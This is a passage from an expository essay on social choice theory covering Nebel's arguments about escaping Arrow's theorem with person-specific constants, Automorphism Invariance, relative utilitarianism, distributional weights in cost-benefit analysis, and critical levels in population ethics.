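Even ordinal information is enough to avoid a dictator. Nebel shows this with a rule he calls Headcount-then-Dictatorship, adapted from the philosopher Christian List. The rule assigns each person i a special value θᵢ and ranks alternatives by how many people are above their special values. If the numbers are equal, it ranks the alternatives by person 1's well-being, then by person 2's if person 1 is equally well off in both, and so on.

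Suppose Ann is person 1, and x puts only her above her special value, while y puts Ann, Bob and Cara above theirs. Then y is better even if Ann is better off in x, so she is not a dictator. The rule uses only the order of each person's own values. Counting the people above their special values does not compare their well-being, for the same reason that adding up ratios to the constants does not.

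This rule is unattractive, since Ann's preference decides every tied headcount, and Nebel offers it only to prove a possibility. But it shows how the escape from Arrow's result works. If all three lives became so bad that nobody was above their own special value in either alternative, everyone could still rank x and y as before, but the headcount would be tied and Ann's preference would decide. The rule therefore escapes Arrow's result by referring to particular values, and it doesn't need a cardinal scale.

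### May a rule single out special values?

Restoring Sen's lesson therefore requires a principle that forbids such references. Nebel formulates one in terms of automorphisms, which are one-to-one mappings of a structure onto itself that preserve all its relations. If only the order of Ann's values matters, any mapping of her values onto themselves that keeps their order is an automorphism. If the sizes of the steps between them matter too, the mapping must also stretch or shrink all the steps by the same factor. Under Nebel's principle, Automorphism Invariance, two profiles must yield the same overall ranking if an automorphism of the value structure turns one into the other.

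Without interpersonal comparisons, multiplying all of Bob's gains and losses by ten while leaving Ann's unchanged does not alter any relation in the structure. Automorphism Invariance therefore requires the overall ranking to stay the same, but Interval-Weighted Summation may reverse it because Bob's gains and losses are now ten times larger relative to his constant. Automorphism Invariance implies all the usual invariance conditions, each for the corresponding structure, so it also restores Arrow's dictatorship result.

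One argument for it is that we seem to learn how well off Bob is in one alternative only by comparing that alternative with others, or Bob with other people. If so, we could never tell whether his steps have their actual sizes or are all ten times larger. If the overall ranking depended on which of these is true, we could not know the correct ranking.

Nebel sees no reason why we must be able to know it, and he notes that many pairs would be ranked the same either way, such as when one alternative is better for everyone. He also rejects the assumption that we must discover how well off people are before working out which alternative is better. We might instead start with a judgment that one alternative is better overall, and use it to learn about people's well-being and the correct rule.

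This second reply is the more persuasive one for Interval-Weighted Summation. The rule requires only the ratio of each actual gain or loss to the constant, and judgments about actual trade-offs are evidence about those ratios. They are less helpful for working out how the ranking would change if everything mattered ten times more to Bob.

Another argument is that there is no difference to know about. Some philosophers hold that the masses of all things could not have been double what they are, because mass consists only in relations such as one thing's being twice as massive as another. On a similar view of well-being, multiplying all of Bob's gains and losses by ten would give another description of the same facts.

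Nebel gives three replies. First, the argument about mass relies on known physical laws, which make a universal doubling undetectable. In ethics, the laws are what is in dispute, and if the correct law contains a constant, the two profiles differ in which alternatives are better. Second, two possibilities may differ even if we can't tell them apart. We may be unable to rule out that an evil demon produces all our experiences, but a world with the demon is still different from one without. Third, a profile might represent something we can't rule out rather than something that could really have been the case. Before chemists discovered the composition of water, they couldn't rule out that it was something other than H₂O, even if it could not have been anything else.

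The last reply works only if there is a fact about the size of Bob's gains of which we might be ignorant. Many sceptics about interpersonal comparisons hold a preference-based theory of well-being, and some of them will deny that there is such a fact. If the strength of Bob's preferences consists only in which gambles he would accept, multiplying all his preferences by ten changes nothing, because he would still make the same choices. Such a sceptic can still assign weights to people's actual preferences. But when Bob's preferences change, on her view there is no fact about which of his new gains is as large as an old one, so she cannot say what it would mean for his constant to stay the same. Nebel's escape from Arrow's theorem is therefore open to people who believe in amounts of well-being that they cannot compare between persons, but it is harder to combine with the view that well-being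 consists only of relations among a single person's options.

Nebel's positive reason for rejecting Automorphism Invariance is that it excludes theories that seem reasonable, even if well-being is fully comparable. Prioritarians, for example, give more weight to the worse off. In one prioritarian rule, λ is a constant amount of well-being, a life with well-being v scores −e^(−v/λ), and the scores are added up. If two people each have λ, their scores add up to about −0.736. If one has half of λ and the other twice λ, the sum is about −0.742, so equality is better. If all four amounts are halved, the sums become −1.213 and −1.147, so inequality is better. Automorphism Invariance forbids this reversal. If lives can be bad as well as good, it also rules out every other prioritarian rule that is continuous, meaning roughly that if one outcome is better than another, it remains better after sufficiently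 small changes in well-being.

The principle also threatens judgments outside ethics. How democratic a country is depends on several things, such as turnout, civil liberties and the independence of its judges. Some of these may be things that can only be ranked, while others have a richer scale. Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that no overall ranking based on such mixed information can meet a set of plausible conditions, including an invariance condition. Hedden and Nebel respond by replacing numbers with degrees, as Nebel did for well-being, and denying that a ranking must stay the same through real changes in those degrees. They also find that a version of the theorem holds even for a single profile if the alternatives are varied enough and only the listed dimensions affect the ranking.

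Nebel grants that a theory without special values is simpler, and that some uses of them are absurd. If people's values have only an order, for example, one could pick an arbitrary utility function for each person and declare the sum of the numbers morally important, which would make every value special. Interval-Weighted Summation is much more modest, but it still needs a constant for each person. Since multiplying all the constants by the same number changes nothing, a population of a million requires 999,999 independent ratios. Newton's law of gravity needs only one constant for all bodies. Nebel answers, as he did in *Utils and Shmutils*, that simplicity is not decisive, since "true theories are better than false ones, however elegant". This shows that a theory can make sense without satisfying Automorphism Invariance, but a sceptic would still need a reason to believe in so many constants.

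### Two theorems about additive well-being

In *Extensive measurement in social choice* (2024), Nebel proved a result that at first seems to contradict the 2021 claim. He returns to Arrow's setting, in which a procedure receives only each person's ranking, but adds a way of combining alternatives. For example, we can put two bundles of public goods together or let one history follow another. He assumes that each person's ranking of the combinations obeys the axioms that let us measure length by laying rods end to end. Each person then has a ratio scale on which the utility of a combination is the sum of the utilities of its parts, without any interpersonal comparisons.

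Nebel imposes three conditions on the overall ranking:

- Weak Pareto, as in Arrow's theorem.
- Ratio IIA, which says that the ranking of x and y may depend only on how each person ranks x, y and the combinations that consist of copies of them.
- Extensive Social Preference, which says that the overall ranking must itself obey the axioms for combining rods.

Only strong dictatorships meet all three conditions. In a strong dictatorship, the overall ranking is the same as one person's ranking, ties included. In outline, the third condition requires the overall ranking to have an additive scale, and together with the Pareto condition this makes the scale a weighted sum of people's utilities. But Ratio IIA implies that rescaling one person's utilities leaves the ranking unchanged. If two people had positive weights, we could reverse some rankings by scaling up one person's utilities enough, so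 only one person can have a positive weight.

Ratio IIA is the axiom that rules out person-specific constants. From Ann's ranking of x, y and their combinations, we can infer whether x is, say, three times as good for her as y, but not how either compares with a constant amount of her well-being. We could instead divide each person's utilities by her utility for a third alternative, a, that is good for everyone. The resulting sum meets the other two conditions and has no dictator, but it violates Ratio IIA because the ranking of x and y now depends on a. Nebel found the same fault in Gauthier's proposal.

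The independence condition of 2021 is more permissive, because its profiles contain amounts of well-being and not just rankings. If everything becomes twice as good for Ann, her ranking stays the same, so the input to Arrow's procedure doesn't change, but the input to Nebel's earlier rule does. The two results are compatible because only the 2021 result concerns rules that can use constant amounts of each person's well-being.

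Even without constants, non-dictatorial procedures exist if we give up Extensive Social Preference. For instance, when two alternatives are good for both Ann and Bob, we can rank them by the product of the two utilities. Doubling Bob's numbers doubles every product, so the order stays the same. Nebel describes a rule of this kind that also covers neutral and bad alternatives, but that rule ranks a gain for Ann alone above a gain for Bob alone, whatever their sizes.

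Every procedure that meets Ratio IIA and Strong Pareto must show such favouritism. Suppose one treated Ann and Bob alike, and write Ann's utility first. Then (2, 0) is as good as (0, 2), which is better than (0, 1), so (2, 0) is better than (0, 1). By the same reasoning, (0, 2) is better than (1, 0). But if we halve Ann's numbers and double Bob's, the first ranking implies that (1, 0) is better than (0, 2), which contradicts the second.

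Nebel's other main theorem adds full interpersonal comparisons and lets the population vary. A profile now ranks lives, so it can represent Ann as better off in x than Bob is in y. Rescaling must use the same factor for everyone to preserve these comparisons. Nebel keeps Weak Pareto and Extensive Social Preference, adapts Ratio IIA to the new profiles, and requires that the ranking not depend on people's identities within a fixed population. Only classical utilitarianism, which ranks alternatives by total well-being, meets these conditions.

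The proof first shows that adding a person with zero well-being makes a population neither better nor worse. Any two populations can therefore be compared as if they had the same size, by adding people with zero well-being to the smaller one. The overall ranking must again follow a weighted sum of well-being, but impartiality now makes the weights equal, whereas before there had to be a dictator.

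Nebel considers impartiality a fundamental requirement, and he concludes that Arrow's framework remains inadequate for conflicts of interest even when each person's well-being has a ratio scale, at least if only well-being matters. He also thinks some people are clearly better off than others, and he offers the constants of 2021 to people who disagree.

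## Choosing the weights: cost-benefit analysis and future people

Quantity-Weighted Summation requires a constant weight for each person, but Harsanyi's theorem does not determine these weights. In 1955 Harsanyi thought that without interpersonal comparisons the choice of weights must be arbitrary and depend on our "personal value judgments". By 1977 he thought that choosing them rationally requires such comparisons. In his view, we must know how much weight we are really giving to Ann and to Bob, and we can find out only by converting their utilities into the same unit.

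Nebel rejects this later argument. The car dealer can set his rates for mass and volume without first deciding which should be more expensive, a question that makes no sense. Similarly, we can look for a gain to Ann and a gain to Bob that seem equally important morally, and use those gains as the constants without having to think that they are equally large.

Suppose we judge that curing Ann's migraines is as important as restoring Bob's hearing. These two gains become the constants. If a better job is as good for Ann as an even chance of the cure, it is half as good for her as the cure, so it counts for 1/2. It outweighs any loss to Bob less than half as large as his gain from hearing again. A single judgment of importance therefore settles every trade-off between Ann and Bob, and we can test that judgment against our other judgments. If we also think that Ann's getting the better job matters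 more than restoring Bob's hearing, we have to revise one of them.

### What could make two gains equally important?

A utilitarian who believes in interpersonal comparisons can say that gains are equally important if they are equally large. A sceptic needs another basis for judging importance, and the obvious one is what the gains consist of. She might hold, for instance, that restoring someone's hearing is equally important whoever that person is.

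The difficulty, which Nebel does not discuss, is that the weights depend on which good we treat as equally important for everyone. Suppose that hearing is worth as much to Ann as two extra years of life, and as much to Bob as four. If restoring hearing is equally important for both, a year of life counts for 1/2 when Ann gets it and 1/4 when Bob does. If a year of life is equally important for both, restoring Bob's hearing counts twice as much as restoring Ann's. Both standards sound fair, but they conflict. A utilitarian would want to know whether Bob cares more than Ann about hearing or less about living longer. The sceptic thinks that question has no answer. She could say that hearing has a special moral status, perhaps because people need it to take part in social life, but then her weights would depend on more than facts about well-being.

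Impartiality raises a similar problem. The usual test is to swap Ann's and Bob's levels of well-being and require the two outcomes to be equally good. Without interpersonal comparisons, Ann cannot have the level that Bob had, so nobody can carry out the test. The sceptic also cannot require the constants to be equal, because on her view they are neither equal nor unequal.

She can still demand that we choose the constants impartially, using a single rule that applies to everyone and names nobody, such as "use the value of an extra year of life to that person". This requirement prevents us from favouring our friends, but it leaves much of the choice open, since the hearing rule and the year-of-life rule both satisfy it.

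### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism is another rule that treats everyone alike. It assigns 0 to each person's worst available outcome and 1 to her best, and then adds up everyone's numbers. Comparisons with gambles determine the numbers in between. If an outcome is as good for Ann as a 70 per cent chance of her best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of her worst, it gets 0.7.

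The economists Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive this rule by adding an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's premises. The axiom applies when two people disagree about two lotteries and everyone else is indifferent. If moving from one lottery to the other raises one person's number by as much as it lowers the other's, the two lotteries must be equally good overall. By Harsanyi's theorem, the overall ranking follows a weighted sum of the scaled numbers. If Ann gains d and Bob loses d, the axiom requires that

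w(Ann) × d − w(Bob) × d = 0,

so their weights are equal. To make sure that every pair of people faces such a case, the proof assumes that for each person there are two lotteries that differ in value for her and for nobody else.

Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure rests on the value judgment that people should be treated as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. They cite the economist Lionel Robbins, who argued in 1938 that this assumption belongs to ethics rather than science. They also mention Nebel's idea that weights might carry units, but assume that everyone's utilities have the same unit.

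A sceptic could drop that assumption and read each scaled number as the ratio of a person's gain to the distance between her worst and best outcomes. The rule then looks like Nebel's, with this distance as the constant, except that the distance depends on which outcomes are available. In the table below, x and y tie when they are the only options. Adding z, which is twice as good for Ann as x, doubles her distance and halves her scaled number for x.

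| Alternative | Ann | Bob | Scaled sum without z | Scaled sum with z | Sum with both constants fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z | 2 | 0 | – | 1 | 2 |

Now y ranks above x, although both are as good for Ann and Bob as before. Nebel found the same fault in Gauthier's proposal. With fixed constants, x and y remain tied and z is best.

We could avoid the problem by measuring each person's range from the worst life possible for her to the best, whatever the current options are. Her range would then be a constant, and relative utilitarianism would become a version of Nebel's rule. This works only if each person has a best and a worst possible life, which is far from obvious.

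Scaling to the available options, however, uses only a person's ranking of lotteries, so Bob's numbers stay the same if all his preferences become ten times stronger. This is an advantage for sceptics who see no real difference between those two cases. They have no use for fixed constants, but they can still use relative utilitarianism if they let z affect the ranking of x and y.

### Dollars as weights

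Governments add up gains and losses to different people when they use cost-benefit analysis. In its simplest form, the method measures a gain by what the person would pay for it and a loss by the compensation she would need, and a project passes if the total gains exceed the total losses. Nebel does not apply his rule to this method, but the two are similar. If we set each person's constant at the amount of good that one dollar does for her, dividing a small gain by the constant gives roughly the number of dollars she would pay for it.

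On this reading, economists who reject interpersonal comparisons can add up dollars without contradicting themselves. But they have still chosen a set of weights, because they count a dollar's worth of benefit as equally important whoever receives it.

Suppose a project would mean a gain worth $300 for someone who earns $200,000 a year and a loss of $100 for each of two people who earn $10,000. The sum in dollars is 300 − 200 = +100, so the project passes. If we instead set each person's constant at the good that one per cent of her income does for her, the unit is $2,000 for the high earner and $100 for each low earner. The sum is then 0.15 − 2 = −1.85, so the project fails. It fails whenever a dollar counts more than 1.5 times as much for the low earners as for the high earner, so we can often reach a verdict without settling the exact weights.

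The usual argument for weighting by income, which McKenney gives in *Updating Circular A-4*, is that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. A sceptic about interpersonal comparisons cannot use this argument, because it relies on such a comparison. She could still hold that one per cent of income is a morally better unit than a dollar, and a defender of unweighted dollars could not reply that dollars are neutral.

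She could also point out that the good a dollar does for a person is not constant. Suppose that doubling a person's income is equally good for her whatever she earned before. A dollar then does her twenty times as much good at $10,000 as at $200,000. If the high earner's income fell to $10,000, she would pay only about $15 for an improvement that used to be worth $300 to her, even if it did her just as much good. Cost-benefit analysis would give that improvement one twentieth of its former weight because she had become poorer. On the same assumption, one per cent of her income does her the same good at any income, so it can serve as a true constant. The assumption is only about how each person's own gains compare with one another.

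Changing units can even produce contradictory rankings. Suppose Ann is richer in x than in y, so that a dollar does her 1 unit of good in x and 2 in y, while a dollar always does Bob 1 unit of good. Moving from y to x gives Ann 6 units of well-being and takes 4 from Bob. Valued from y, the move is worth $3 (6/2) to Ann and costs Bob $4, so y is better. Valued from x, the move back costs Ann $6 and gives Bob only $4, so x is better. Adler, in *Well-Being and Equity*, warns that the standard tools of policy analysis, including cost-benefit analysis, may rank outcomes in circles like this. He accepts cost-benefit analysis as a rough proxy for overall well-being but objects that it ignores how well-being is distributed.

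In the United Kingdom, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) counts distributional effects as part of a policy's social value. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* reports that the new guidance more strongly encourages officials to use distributional weights where relevant.

### Does comparability give us a total?

Longtermists, who think our decisions now should give great weight to effects on the distant future, often compare futures that contain different numbers of people. But Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population. If Cara exists in x but not in y, Quantity-Weighted Summation requires the difference between how good x is for her and how good y is for her. There is no such difference unless living can be better or worse for her than never existing, and philosophers disagree about whether that comparison makes sense. The same problem arises when two futures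 contain the same number of people but not all the same people.

A natural alternative is to compare the total well-being in each future, which the sceptic cannot do. Nebel believes that interpersonal comparisons are possible. He also tends to think that there is some way of making them that doesn't depend on judgments of importance, whereas Broome suggests that these judgments determine whose benefit is greater. But well-being may not have a total even if everyone's is comparable.

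Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, explains that if we can compare people's gains and losses, we can add them up for a fixed population. If we can also compare how well off people are, we can work out their average well-being. A total also requires a zero that isn't arbitrary. Suppose that two people have 10 units each in one future and three people have 8 each in another. The totals are 20 and 24, but if we move the zero up by 5, they become 10 and 9, and the order reverses.

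Philosophers and economists have proposed several zeros for well-being, including:

- the value of a life whose addition makes the world neither better nor worse;
- the value of a life that never gets better or worse over time;
- the value that lives approach as they become shorter and shorter;
- the value of never existing.

These may not coincide, and Nebel argues that calling a level zero does not show that people at that level have no well-being. Length has a natural zero because a rod of zero length would add nothing when laid end to end with another. He therefore looks for a way of combining lives that works like laying rods end to end.

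One option is to join stretches of life into a longer life. This works only if the order of the stretches doesn't matter, so a life that gets steadily better can be no better than one with the same stretches in reverse order. It also implies that enough barely worthwhile time is better than any wonderful life, however long. Another option is to combine populations and ask how good the combined population is. But that presupposes that a population's goodness is the sum of its members' well-being, which egalitarians deny, although many of them say they care about total well-being too.

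We could also imagine one person living all the lives in turn. But this approach implies that repeating a good life would always be better, and some theories of personal identity imply that nobody could live such a sequence. Nebel's most elaborate proposal combines the basic facts that make a life good or bad for someone. It avoids these problems, but it assumes that for any collection of such facts about different people, we can find equally good or bad facts about one person that don't interact with each other. He concludes that he doesn't know whether a sum of well-being exists. His doubts also affect his later derivation of classical utilitarianism, which assumes that people's well-being obeys the axioms for combining rods.

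If we do without a natural zero but keep the usual invariance conditions, the ranking of populations must stay the same when we add a constant to everyone's numbers. Given some modest assumptions, adding a person is then an improvement only if she is better off than the average. If everyone's life were horrible, it would be good to create more people whose lives were slightly less horrible. Nebel finds this unacceptable and concludes that we must either find a natural zero or give up the principle behind the invariance conditions, which he had already questioned in 2021.

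### A critical level for each possible person

If we give up that principle, we can use a critical level, which is a level of well-being at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. It doesn't have to be a natural zero. This suggests a way of extending Quantity-Weighted Summation to populations that vary, though Nebel does not propose it. Give each possible person i a critical level cᵢ of her own well-being as well as a constant kᵢ, and rank outcomes by

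V(x) = the sum of [gᵢ(x) − cᵢ]/kᵢ over everyone who exists in x.

Each fraction compares a person's well-being only with other amounts of her own well-being. If the same people exist in both outcomes, the critical levels cancel and the rule reduces to Nebel's. Suppose Cara would have a well-being of 12 on her scale, with a critical level of 10 and a constant of 4. Adding her contributes (12 − 10)/4 = 0.5, which would offset a loss to Ann of half of Ann's constant.

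This makes the formula meaningful for a sceptic but makes the constants much harder to choose. We can ask what matters to Ann and Bob, but we can't do that for people who may be born in a thousand years, so we need general rules to set their constants and also their critical levels. Rules that seem equally fair can disagree, as the hearing and year-of-life standards did.

Many longtermists also argue that a person's well-being matters equally whenever they live. A sceptic about interpersonal comparisons can't accept this as a claim about equal amounts of well-being. If someone proposes larger constants for future people, which would make their gains count for less, the sceptic can't object that this gives future people less weight than us. She can only criticise the rule for choosing the constants, for example because it depends on dates of birth.

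When a future population is large, small differences in these choices can determine which outcome is better. Suppose a future contains an extra million people, each above her critical level by one thousandth of her constant. Together they contribute 1,000, enough to outweigh 999 existing people each losing an amount equal to their whole constant. If we raise each extra person's critical level by two thousandths of her constant, the same million people contribute −1,000, and it would be better if they never existed. A longtermist who rejects interpersonal comparisons would therefore need very precise grounds for choosing the critical levels of people we know almost nothing about.
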